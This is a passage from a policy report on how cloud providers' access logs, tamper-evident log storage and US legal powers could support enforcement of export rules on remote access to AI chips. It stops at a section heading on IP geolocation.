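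The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security measures for federal computer systems includes AU-3, which sets out what an audit record should contain. As reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records*, AU-3 says a record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things associated with it. In the accompanying discussion, NIST suggests matching log fields, such as time stamps, source and destination addresses, user or process identifiers, and whether the event succeeded or failed.

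Renting out AI chips does not by itself bind a commercial cloud provider to AU-3, but the control is a convenient yardstick. It has limits for export control because NIST wrote it for security staff investigating a system they run themselves. "Where" can mean only which machine, and AU-3 does not require a provider to know which country a user was in or who owns the user's employer. AU-3 also sets no level of precision. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* leaves each organisation to decide how accurate its clocks must be and how long to keep its records.

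### A CloudTrail entry, field by field

AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples* includes a log entry for a command to stop two virtual machines, which are portions of a physical server that behave like separate computers. A command to start 100 GPU servers would produce an entry in the same format.

The `userIdentity` field records who made the request. Here it is a user called Nikki in account 777788889999, whose session began at 21:11:57 without multi-factor authentication. For export control, the account number matters more than the user's name because AWS can match the number to a contract and a company.

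The eventTime field shows 21:14:20 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 19 July 2023, so Nikki gave the order 2 minutes and 23 seconds after the session began. The eventSource field identifies the service as EC2, which rents out virtual machines, and eventName identifies the action as StopInstances.

The awsRegion field shows where the request went, not where the user was. In the example it is us-east-1, AWS's name for its data centres in northern Virginia. The sourceIPAddress field shows the address the request came from. Here it is 192.0.2.0, which internet standards reserve for documentation, so it belongs to no real user.

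AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* explains the remaining fields. The userAgent field describes the software that sent the request, such as a browser or AWS's command-line program. The software supplies this description itself, so a user can easily falsify it. The requestParameters field contains the details of the request, and responseElements contains what AWS did in response. A provider counting chips should use responseElements, because a customer who asks for up to 100 servers may receive only 60. CloudTrail leaves out either field if it exceeds 100 kilobytes.

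If the request failed, an errorCode field gives the reason. Each entry has a unique eventID. When one action involves two customers' accounts, each customer receives a separate entry, and a sharedEventID links the two so an analyst does not count the action twice.

These fields cover all six items in AU-3. For export control, the entry still lacks the customer's ultimate parent, the period for which the chips ran, and the source port, which can be essential for tracing a shared address.

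### How Azure and Google compare

Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud divide their logs similarly. Azure's activity log records changes to a customer's resources, with the caller, the caller's IP address, the operation and the time. It leaves out requests that only read information, whereas Amazon's CloudTrail includes many of them, marked as read-only. Google's Admin Activity log records the caller's email address, IP address and software, and customers cannot turn it off.

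The companies differ more in how long they keep entries by default. The periods below come from the three companies' 2025 documentation, and a provider can change them at any time.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management log | CloudTrail event history, 90 days | Activity log, 90 days | Admin Activity log, 400 days |
| Sign-in log | In CloudTrail, 90 days | Entra ID, 7 days free or 30 days with a paid plan | Login audit log, about six months |
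| Data log | Off; the customer adds data events to a trail | Off; the customer adds a diagnostic setting | Off for most services; 30 days once on |
| Network flow log | Off | Off | Off on most networks |

All of these periods are much shorter than the five years in part 762. When a two-year tenancy ended, even Google's 400 days of logs would no longer cover its first months. The table shows only what customers can see, and the companies presumably keep other records for billing and security. A smaller operator that builds its service on open-source software may have no comparable defaults and has to choose every setting itself.

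### When an account stands for more than one person

A log entry identifies a credential, such as a password or an access key. If five engineers share one key, the log doesn't show which of them made each request. This is a serious problem in a criminal case against one of them, but less serious under section 744.24, where it is usually enough to know which company was using the chips. Shared keys are a problem under that section when people from two companies use the same one.

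Roles can also obscure who used a system. A company creates a role such as "cluster administrator" that engineers take on for an hour or two, so that they don't need permanent permissions. The log entry then names the role and a session, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. The person taking on the role normally chooses the session's name, which may not identify them. AWS's own example is "MySessionName". AWS can also record a sourceIdentity, which preserves the original user's identity even when one role takes on another, but only if the customer's administrator has set it up. The provider may have no control over that.

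Many large companies also let staff sign in through the employer's directory. The cloud log may then contain only an identifier, such as a long string of letters and digits, while the employer holds the matching name. Investigators may not be able to rely on the employer for that name if it is the one under investigation, so the provider should ask for the name when it creates the user.

AU-3 does not prevent any of this, because a role is arguably one of the "entities" whose identity must be recorded. NIST's rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information were once stricter. An earlier version, quoted in CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, required organisations to be able to trace actions uniquely to individual users. The current version lists the same six items as AU-3. A provider could apply the older standard to the few people who can start or stop several hundred advanced chips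 and accept role names for everyone else.

The user named in an access record may be software. If a customer sets AWS to add servers automatically when demand rises, an AWS service places the resulting orders, and the entry names that service. To find the person responsible, an investigator has to look for the earlier entry in which someone set up the automatic rule, which may date from months before the chips were first used.

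### Clocks and time zones

AWS records when it completed each request, using the clock of the machine that handled it, and generally synchronises its clocks through a standard internet protocol. The clocks on a tenant's own servers may be less accurate. If a server's clock is three minutes slow, an SSH login that it records at 10:00 took place at 10:03 and will not match the provider's flow records. NIST recommends combining records into one audit trail whose time stamps agree within a stated tolerance, and gives hundreds or tens of milliseconds as examples.

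Time zones can cause larger errors. Suppose a data centre in Kuala Lumpur records that a Chinese-owned tenant received its 800th H100 at 02:14 on 19 November 2026, the day the remote access rule took effect. That was 18:14 UTC and 13:14 in Washington, both on 18 November. An investigator who saw only "19 November, 02:14" could put the change of use on the wrong side of the effective date. Recording every time in UTC avoids the problem.

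Entries can also arrive late. AWS adds a note to an entry when heavy traffic or a fault has delayed it. An analyst who sorts entries by arrival would get the order of events wrong. A provider that searches its logs on the day an investigator asks may need to repeat the search later to catch late entries.

### Why a shared address needs a port number

IPv4, the older and still common form of IP address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. The central pool ran out in February 2011, and internet companies increasingly put many customers behind one address. They do this with network address translation (NAT), which is called carrier-grade NAT when used at large scale.

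NAT uses port numbers to distinguish connections that share an address. When a customer opens a website, the carrier's equipment replaces the customer's private address and port with a public address and, typically, a different port. It records the change so that it can deliver the reply to the right customer. As the industry group M3AAWG explains, a log elsewhere on the internet can record only the public address and port. If the cloud provider keeps the address but discards the port, the carrier cannot tell which of its customers made the connection.

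The number of people involved can be large. An address has 65,536 ports. If a carrier sets aside the first 1,024 and gives each customer a block of 1,008, then:

64,512 ÷ 1,008 = 64 customers per address

An access record that gives only the IP address leaves the investigator with 64 possible households. If it also gives the port, 40,211, the investigator can trace the connection to the customer who held ports 39,328 to 40,335 when it was made.

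The time of access has to be exact because carriers reuse ports. Some reassign a port almost immediately and others wait several minutes, and the server's operator cannot tell which. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a recommendation on logging as RFC 6302 in June 2011. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues) asks operators of servers that log incoming addresses to log the source port as well, with a time accurate to the second. Durand and colleagues prefer UTC to local time with an offset because someone may drop the offset when passing the record on.

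The recommendation also covers load balancers, which receive connections and spread them over many servers. Those servers may receive only the load balancer's address, so the load balancer has to keep the record.

After revelations about government surveillance, a participant on the IETF Internet Area mailing list raised privacy concerns about the three-year-old recommendation to log port numbers (*Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers*, 2014). In a reply on the same list (2014), another participant saw "no compelling reason" to change it, since protecting customers and the public mattered as much as privacy. The concern has some force, because when 64 households share an address, a port number can single out one of them, though this also spares the other 63 from investigation.

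AWS's published list of CloudTrail fields has no source port, so a CloudTrail entry alone falls short of RFC 6302. Flow records and SSH logs usually include the port. A provider can find the missing port by matching the address and time of a CloudTrail entry to a flow record, if it has kept both and their clocks agree.

For large tenants the port is often unnecessary, because a company's office usually has its own fixed address. The port matters most when an engineer connects from home or over a mobile network. Even then, it helps only while the carrier still has its record of which customer was assigned which address and port.

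### Addresses that do not show where the user is

Some addresses in a log cannot identify a place, because organisations everywhere reuse the same private ranges, such as those beginning with 10, inside their own networks. If a tenant reaches AWS through a private connection, sourceIPAddress may contain one of these addresses. A provider cannot look up a country for it, as it would for a public address. The log entry also identifies the private connection, however, so it is more useful to find out which company owns that connection and which offices it serves.

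The recorded address may also be that of a cloud server. If the engineer sends a request from a program running on a rented server in Malaysia, the log shows that server's address even though the engineer is elsewhere. For requests that an AWS service makes itself, CloudTrail shows the service's name or a label such as "AWS Internal" instead of an address. An investigator has to trace the request back to the session in which a person first connected to the server.

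Corporate gateways produce location errors that look more plausible. A multinational company may send all its employees' traffic through one security gateway in Frankfurt, so an engineer in Shenzhen appears in the log with a German address. The company is not hiding anything, and its network staff could say where the engineer was, but the provider cannot tell from its own records. The provider should therefore mark known gateway addresses and ask large tenants to list theirs.

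### Bare metal and resale

In a bare-metal lease, the provider hands over whole physical servers, and the tenant installs and runs the operating system. After the handover, the provider may see no logins. It still has the lease and the machines' serial numbers, and it can measure the traffic crossing its routers and the electricity the servers draw. A flow record might show a connection to the port that SSH normally uses, but it would not include a user name and may not show whether the login succeeded.

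Power use can help inspectors identify large training runs. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100 of them at full load draw about a megawatt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes long periods of high power use as typical of large training runs and suggests that inspectors could use power consumption to roughly estimate the number of calculations performed. It also notes that nobody has systematically tested whether software can still distinguish AI training from other work when customers deliberately disguise it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had already suggested that customers could do this by adding noise to the pattern of use or splitting a job across accounts or providers.

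A bare-metal provider cannot see which engineer logged in, but it knows how many chips it leased, to whom and from what date, which is most of the information needed for the threshold test under section 744.24. The recommender exemption is harder to check, because power use and network traffic give little indication of a job's purpose.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is a new source of evidence about the chips themselves. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to run the tool. It verifies the location and identity of Nvidia's products and already monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips. It could confirm that 800 H100s are still in Malaysia, but their tenant could change without the chips moving.

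Resale is harder to deal with. Suppose a Malaysian reseller leases 1,000 H100s and passes 800 of them to a subsidiary of a group in Shenzhen. The data centre has one customer, one contract and perhaps one set of roles. BIS wrote the remote access rule to cover "direct or indirect access", so using a reseller does not avoid the rule. But the evidence is in the reseller's customer list, so the data centre's contract has to require the reseller to provide each large end customer's name and ultimate parent, the number of chips it uses and the dates. The data centre also needs some way to check the answers, such as giving each end customer a separate account or block of servers so that its own logs distinguish between them.

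AWS partly addresses the related case of an outside company managing a customer's systems. When that company acts under temporary delegated access, AWS records its account number in a field called invokedByDelegate. The field identifies the company but not the employee, and it does not cover a reseller that opens an account in its own name.

### Usage records for the computing threshold

To test a tenant against the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, a provider needs to know how much computing power the tenant could use at any one time. Providers already have much of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes using cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, calls providers "inherently record keepers" because they need technical data for billing and for managing their machines. These data include chip type and the number of chip-hours.

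The provider needs the start and end time of each allocation, not just a monthly total of chip-hours, because the threshold depends on how many chips a tenant holds at once.

The exact model of chip matters just as much. When BIS set national quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each. That is close to the figure for an H100, but for newer chips it is badly out of date:

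400 H100s × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP

400 B200s × 36,000 = 14,400,000 TPP

A record that reads "400 GPUs" therefore cannot show whether the tenant needs attention.

The provider also has to add up accounts that belong to the same customer. Suppose one subsidiary of a Chinese group has rented 60 eight-chip H100 servers since 1 March, and at 10:00 on 2 March another rents 40 in the same data centre:

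60 × 8 × 15,832 = 7,599,360 TPP

40 × 8 × 15,832 = 5,066,240 TPP

7,599,360 + 5,066,240 = 12,665,600 TPP

Neither account reaches the threshold, but together they have exceeded it since 10:00 on 2 March. The provider can detect this by keeping a running total for each ultimate parent, adding the TPP of every allocation when it starts and subtracting it when it ends. Morrison Foerster read the rule as counting capacity across linked data centres, so the total has to include those sites. The provider should also record reserved chips that the tenant leaves idle, since BIS may count what a tenant can use at any time.

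This method works only within one provider, so it misses a tenant that divides its work between unconnected providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends standard reports that a regulator could combine across providers to find the tenant's total use, but the remote access rule does not appear to create such a system.

### A minimum record

The following fields would let an investigator answer most questions about a large tenant. Not all of them belong in every log line. A provider can keep facts about the customer and its allocations in separate files and link them to the access log by account number.

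| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Account number and legal name of the customer | Connects a login to a contract |
| Ultimate parent, its headquarters and the date of the last check | Applies the ownership test and groups related accounts |
| Reseller and end customer, where they differ | Covers indirect access |
| User or role, and the original user behind a role | Identifies the person or team |
| Credential identifier and method of login | Helps to detect shared or stolen credentials |
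| Action and outcome | Separates completed orders from failed attempts |
| Time in UTC, accurate to the second or better | Orders events and allows a carrier to trace a shared address |
| Source IP address and source port | Identifies the connection |
| Type of address: public, private, gateway or cloud service | Prevents a misleading country lookup |
| Data centre, and any sites linked to it | Shows which chips to count together |
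| Chip model, number of chips and machine identifiers | Gives the computing power in TPP |
| Start and end of each allocation | Shows how much the tenant held at any moment |
| Destination and size of large outgoing transfers | May reveal a download of model weights |
| Purpose of the work, as the tenant declares it | Supports or undermines a claim to the recommender exemption |
| Unique entry number | Prevents double counting and connects related records |

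Two of these fields, the source port and the original user behind a role, are often missing from default logs and impossible to reconstruct later. A provider that can make only a few changes should start by recording these two fields and its resellers' end customers.

A large provider might record 100 million events a day across all its customers. At one kilobyte each:

100,000,000 × 1 kilobyte = 100 gigabytes a day

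100 gigabytes × 365 × 5 = 182,500 gigabytes, or about 183 terabytes

At two cents per gigabyte per month, the full five-year archive costs about $3,650 a month before compression, which often shrinks text logs to a tenth of their size or less.

Logging data reads can push the number of entries above the estimate. If a training job reads 100 million small images from the provider's storage and the storage service logs every read, the job produces a full day's worth of entries each time it goes through the images. Those entries add almost nothing to an export investigation, because the images never leave the data centre. A provider can skip internal reads and log large transfers to outside addresses, which are far fewer and include the download of a finished model.

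## Protecting access records and getting them to investigators

The company that keeps an access log may itself have broken the law. When a data centre rents chips to a Chinese-owned tenant without a licence, it can be the party that needed the licence under section 744.24. It then has good reason to delete or edit the tenant's entries, or to switch logging off before the tenant arrives. Gooding reports in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* that in December 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and others. The charges are unproven, but an operator willing to hide servers would probably also be willing to edit logs.

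Most companies design their security logs to catch outside attackers and dishonest employees. An export investigator also needs safeguards against the company that runs the log.

### Chaining entries together

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32-byte hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An auditor who has kept only a log's hash can therefore check later whether the log has changed.

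A hash chain extends this check to a log that keeps growing. The provider hashes the first entry, joins the result to the second entry, hashes the two together, and continues in the same way:

C1 = hash(entry 1)

C2 = hash(C1 + entry 2)

C3 = hash(C2 + entry 3)

Here the plus sign means placing one item after the other. Suppose entry 1 shows that a tenant received 800 H100s, and the operator later changes the number to 700 to bring the tenant below the threshold. This changes C1 and every later hash. Deleting or inserting an entry also changes every hash from that point on.

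The operator can then recompute every hash from the altered entry onward, which a computer does quickly. The new chain is internally consistent, so only someone who kept a hash from before the alteration can detect the change. If the operator had sent C3 to an outside auditor on the day it was first computed, the auditor's copy would not match the recomputed C3. If nobody outside the operator's organization holds any of the hashes, the chain gives almost no protection against tampering by the operator.

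Checking a hash chain is also slow. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, considered a log of 80 million events. An auditor would need 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes of data, to confirm one randomly chosen event.

### Proving one entry among a billion

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented, makes the proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs, like the rounds of a knockout tournament. With eight entries, the provider first hashes each entry to get H1 to H8. It then combines neighbouring hashes:

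H12 = hash(H1 + H2), and likewise H34, H56 and H78

H1234 = hash(H12 + H34), and likewise H5678

root = hash(H1234 + H5678)

The root depends on all eight entries. The provider can prove that entry 3 is in the log without showing the auditor the other seven. It gives the auditor entry 3 and the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678. If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, nobody has changed entry 3.

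Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a billion entries therefore needs about 30:

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 entries

30 × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

Crosby and Wallach's history tree can need up to twice as many hashes because its proofs must also cover the path to the newest entry. Their prototype still produced a proof of only about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. An investigator could use such a proof to check one tenant's session without receiving other customers' records.

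The operator must also show that the current log extends earlier versions without changing them. For example, if the log had four entries on Monday, with root H1234, and eight on Friday, the operator supplies H5678. The auditor hashes H1234 and H5678 together and compares the result with Friday's root. A match shows that the first four entries are unchanged. Logs of other lengths need a few more hashes, but the method is the same.

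A dishonest operator might keep two logs, each of which would pass these tests, and show one to BIS and the other to its chip supplier. Crosby and Wallach therefore require that at least one auditor be honest, and that either the auditors compare the roots they receive or the operator publish each root so that everyone sees the same one.

Their design can also help a provider delete records that privacy law doesn't allow it to keep. Each entry has a label, such as the number of chips the tenant holds, and each combined hash has the highest number among the entries beneath it. Before deleting a block of old entries, the provider keeps the block's top hash and its label. If the label is "4 chips", an auditor can confirm that the block contained no entry for a tenant with 800 chips. This works only if the provider labelled the entries correctly.

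Speed is not a serious obstacle. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, or 10,500 when other hardware created the digital signatures. A provider that logs 100 million events a day averages about 1,160 a second.

### Amazon's signed digest files

AWS's CloudTrail uses a simpler version of these methods. It produces a digest file every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the file lists the log files delivered during that hour, the hash of each, and the previous digest's digital signature. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check.

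According to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, each digest's signature covers the digest's closing time, storage location and hash, along with the previous digest's signature. Including the previous signature links the hourly digests in a chain. To check a log file, an investigator first verifies the digest's signature, then hashes the log file and compares the result with the hash in the digest.

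CloudTrail's log file integrity check detects changed or deleted log files and digests, but it covers only log files named in a digest. The check is on by default for new trails created on the AWS website. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* shows that customers who create a trail from the command line have to request it.

AWS's signature is useful evidence against a tenant, who cannot forge it, but it does not give similar protection against AWS, which holds the key. A small Malaysian operator that signs its own logs could likewise alter an entry and sign the new version. To detect the change, BIS would need an outside party that had kept the earlier signature or hash.

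### Entries that were false or never existed

Hashes reveal later changes but cannot show whether an entry was true when the operator made it. An operator can record a Shenzhen group's subsidiary as an independent Singapore company and keep that false entry unchanged for five years. It can also leave 100 servers out of the logging system. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* makes a similarly limited claim, that validation shows what happened to a file after CloudTrail delivered it.

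Crosby and Wallach partly address missing entries by having the log's clients check that the operator has recorded their events. That works in many businesses because the customer wants an accurate record. But a tenant evading export controls wants the same gap in the log as the operator does, so neither will complain.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, shows how a designer can discourage gaps in the logs. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that the system uses the Merkle tree design. Major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, so a website owner who stays out of the logs loses visitors. AI chips have no equivalent safeguard, so they will run a training job whether or not anyone logs it.

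Regular status entries would make some gaps visible. If each of 100 servers recorded once a minute which tenant held it, the log would gain 144,000 entries a day, and an hour of missing entries from one server would stand out. The operator could still invent the status entries or omit the server. An auditor therefore needs records that the operator did not create, such as the chip supplier's list of serial numbers, the electricity bill, and traffic records from the network company that connects the building. Faking all of these consistently is much harder than editing one log.

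### Copies outside the operator's reach

A hash can show that someone has deleted a file, but it cannot restore the file. Crosby and Wallach call it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from destroying the records it holds, and leave that problem to be solved by keeping additional copies.

The simplest precaution is to send log entries, within seconds, to a separate account whose administrators don't run the servers. This stops an engineer who controls the training cluster from erasing the evidence, although the engineer's employer may still control both accounts. Write-once storage, such as AWS's Object Lock, lets a provider set a date before which nobody, including the account's owner, can overwrite or delete a file. Closing the whole AWS account still removes the files. Write-once storage also helps meet the requirement in part 762 for a storage system that prevents alteration, but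 a provider that locks every customer's records for five years will have trouble complying with the GDPR.

If an operator may be complicit, it is best for an independent custodian to hold a copy of the access records. The custodian could be an audit firm, or an escrow company that releases the records only on agreed conditions. The provider can encrypt the copy and give the key to a second custodian, so that neither custodian can read the tenants' data alone. The chip exporter could also hold the copy, though it has a commercial interest in keeping the customer.

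A cheaper option is to deposit only the root of the Merkle tree every hour. Over five years, that comes to:

24 × 365 × 5 = 43,800 roots

43,800 × 32 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes

The roots reveal nothing about the tenants, so the operator could send them abroad with little legal difficulty. Investigators could use them to detect a rewritten log but not to recover a deleted one. BIS could reasonably accept roots alone for small tenants and require a full copy of the log for any tenant near the computing threshold.

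### Asking an American provider for its records

If BIS suspects that a tenant in an American company's Malaysian data centre belongs to a group in Shenzhen, it can begin by requesting records. Under section 762.7 of the EAR, people in the United States may have to produce the records that the regulations require them to keep, and BIS encourages them to do so voluntarily.

If the provider refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS does not need a judge's approval to issue one, but it cannot punish a refusal itself. The Commerce Department has to ask a federal district court to order compliance.

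The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer communications or computing services to the public from giving the government a customer's records without legal process or the customer's consent. A cloud company may therefore break the law by volunteering a login history to BIS, although a freight company can email BIS an invoice.

Section 2703(c)(2) of title 18 of the US Code lists what a subpoena can obtain:

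- the customer's name and address
- session times and durations
- the start date, length and type of service
- a telephone number or other identifier, including a "temporarily assigned network address"
- the means and source of payment, including card and bank account numbers

The list covers many of the facts that identify a tenant and its logins, but it does not clearly cover how many chips the tenant held or what commands it sent to the cloud. Investigators normally need a court order under section 2703(d) to get other records that do not reveal the content of files or messages. To obtain the order, they must give a judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. They would normally seek a search warrant for content, such as stored messages or model weights.

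This is awkward for BIS because whether a tenant has crossed the threshold depends on its number of chips, and many export cases are civil. BIS could argue that the allocation is the provider's own export record under part 762, but a cautious provider would want a court order before accepting this. The easiest solution is for the provider to require every large tenant to consent in its contract to BIS seeing its ownership papers, allocations and access records.

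A company that leases a whole building to one tenant might also argue that it does not serve "the public". If a court agreed, the 1986 Act's limits on disclosure might not apply, and BIS could seek the allocation records with an ordinary subpoena.

### Preserving a log before it expires

Preparing a subpoena or court order can take longer than a provider keeps its logs. Section 2703(f) therefore lets a government agency, without a judge's approval, require a provider to preserve existing records while the agency obtains legal process. The provider must keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request.

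AWS keeps its default event history for 90 days, so an entry from 2 March disappears around 31 May. A preservation request on 20 May would save it, but one on 10 June would be too late unless the provider had another copy. The request covers existing records and does not require a provider to start logging steps it did not log before.

Deleting records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. That strongly deters an American provider's staff, but is less of a deterrent to people in a country that would not extradite them. A provider may also tell its tenant about a demand for records unless a court forbids it, and the warning gives the tenant time to wipe its own servers.

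### When an American company stores the data abroad

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled it in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it.

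For the tenant BIS suspects, it therefore makes little difference whether the American provider keeps its logs in Kuala Lumpur or Virginia. An American parent has control of its Malaysian subsidiary's logs if it can retrieve them from headquarters, while an American investor with 10 per cent of a Malaysian operator probably doesn't have control of that operator's logs.

The Act does not give American courts jurisdiction over every foreign company. A foreign operator with an office, customers or substantial business in the United States may be subject to their jurisdiction, depending on the facts. An operator that owns a single data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and sells only to Asian customers may not be, even if all its chips are American.

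### Foreign operators with no American presence

Section 762.7 is stricter on paper for companies outside the United States. If the EAR require them to keep a record, they must produce it when an authorised US official asks. But BIS cannot send agents to seize a server in Johor, and an American court order is hard to enforce against a company with no American staff or assets.

BIS has more influence before the operator receives its chips than afterwards. It can make a licence conditional on logging, an independent custodian holding a copy of the logs, tenants' consent to disclosure, and inspections. It can also refuse a licence, including one for more chips, because the applicant's records are inadequate, without proving that anyone broke the law. A prosecutor would have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which missing logs can make harder.

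After delivery, BIS can ask for an end-use check, in which US officials visit the site to confirm that the items are there and that the buyer is using them as agreed. To check the hardware, the officials can count 800 H100s and compare their serial numbers. To check remote access, they also need to see the tenant list, the allocation records and perhaps one session they choose, with a Merkle proof against a root deposited earlier.

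These visits usually need the host government's cooperation. *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*, a hearing summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that China had allowed none for more than two years. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS could put a company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it more difficult, if a government's inaction prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to its blacklist, the Entity List. BIS then completed more than 90 checks in China, according to the summary.

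The policy had consequences for companies that didn't receive a visit. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, told a Senate committee that BIS had added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China for failing to schedule timely checks. The threat of losing supplies can therefore persuade companies, and even their governments, to cooperate where a subpoena cannot. It works best on an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips, and less well on a company set up for one large purchase, which has much less to lose.

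### Laws that forbid disclosure

An operator that is willing to give access logs to foreign investigators may be penalised for it at home. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Its Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban. An exporter that sells H200 chips to a Chinese data centre under the January 2026 rule therefore cannot count on seeing the access logs, even if the sales contract requires the data centre to share them.

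The same bans do not obviously apply to a Chinese company's logs in Malaysia, since the operator stores them outside China. Beijing may still pressure the company not to release them.

Under article 48 of the EU's GDPR, a foreign court's or authority's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though other parts of the GDPR may still permit the transfer. A 1968 French law forbids people to supply commercial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings except through channels provided by treaty.

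American courts can order disclosure even when such a law forbids it, as the Supreme Court held of the French law in *Aérospatiale* (1987). A judge weighs factors such as the importance of the documents and the interests of both countries. A company with business in both countries may then have to choose which law to break, while one with no American presence can follow its local law and ignore the American order.

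Investigators can ask the other government for help instead. The United States has had a mutual legal assistance treaty with Malaysia since 2009, under which each country can obtain evidence for the other in criminal cases. A civil licensing investigation would need another channel. Mutual legal assistance requests often take months, and a government may decline to help if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. It is usually easier for BIS to have the records sent to a lawful custodian from the start than to ask for them after a dispute begins.

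### How many people BIS has to do this work

BIS enforces all these rules with a small staff. In July 2026, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for the 2026 fiscal year. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) described its officials as "overburdened", with more cases and leads than they could handle. They cover all dual-use exports, not just AI chips.

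| Enforcement unit | 2026 fiscal year | Request for 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Funding | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

Fewer than 25 people may be available for inspections. IANS's *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) quotes Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove as saying in February that only 11 officers were conducting end-use checks overseas. The two figures may cover different jobs, or BIS may have hired more people by July.

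The administration requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The request included 290 more enforcement agents and 38 engineers who could assess licences and serve as technical witnesses. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* bill would provide $414.2 million, but a committee bill does not itself release money. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

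BIS collects more from violators than its enforcement unit costs. Peters (2026), who leads that unit, testified that it received $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. In February 2026, BIS announced a single settlement of $252 million with the equipment maker Applied Materials. But Applied Materials is an American company with records and assets that American authorities can reach, so these totals are weak evidence of BIS's chances against a small foreign data centre.

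The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If BIS could prove only that an operator failed to keep its logs, the operator might argue for the $374,000 figure. Renting out 800 H100s at two dollars per chip-hour brings in that much in under ten days, so the fine could cost less than producing the logs.

### Access logs in recent chip cases

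The cases that Kessler and Peters described to Congress in 2026 concerned exports of equipment, software and chips, and neither official mentioned access logs as evidence. Besides Applied Materials, Kessler cited a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems over chip-design software and an indictment over servers diverted through Southeast Asia. Peters cited chip-smuggling cases in Texas and Florida. The Cadence case is the most likely of these to have involved connection records, because companies often deliver software by download.

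This is largely because renting chips to a Chinese-owned company was not generally a violation until the remote access rule took effect, and data centres with existing customers are still in their 90-day transition. Access logs could still help in an ordinary smuggling case. If a server's invoice gives an address in Malaysia but the manufacturer's records show it downloading updates through a network in Shenzhen, investigators have good reason to check whether the server ever reached Malaysia.

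## How an IP address becomes a country and a decision to block

An investigator has to match an IP address to a place before saying that a server connected through Shenzhen. Unlike full telephone numbers, IP addresses don't begin with a country code. The internet never adopted a geographic address plan, as APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, explains in *Geolocation and Starlink* (2025). Providers therefore look addresses up in a geolocation database, usually one they license from a company such as MaxMind, IPinfo, IP2Location or DB-IP.

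Such a database is a long table of address ranges. Each row has a first address, a last address and a country, and often a city and coordinates. To search it, a computer converts the four parts of an IPv4 address into one number. For 203.0.113.77, an address reserved for documentation, the sum is:

(203 × 16,777,216) + (0 × 65,536) + (113 × 256) + 77 = 3,405,803,853

Suppose one row covers 3,405,803,776 to 3,405,804,031 and lists Malaysia. The lookup then returns Malaysia for this address and the other 255 in the range, which engineers write as 203.0.113.0/24 and call a prefix. The lookup takes microseconds and returns the same country every time, even if the evidence for that row is weak.

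### Where the entries come from

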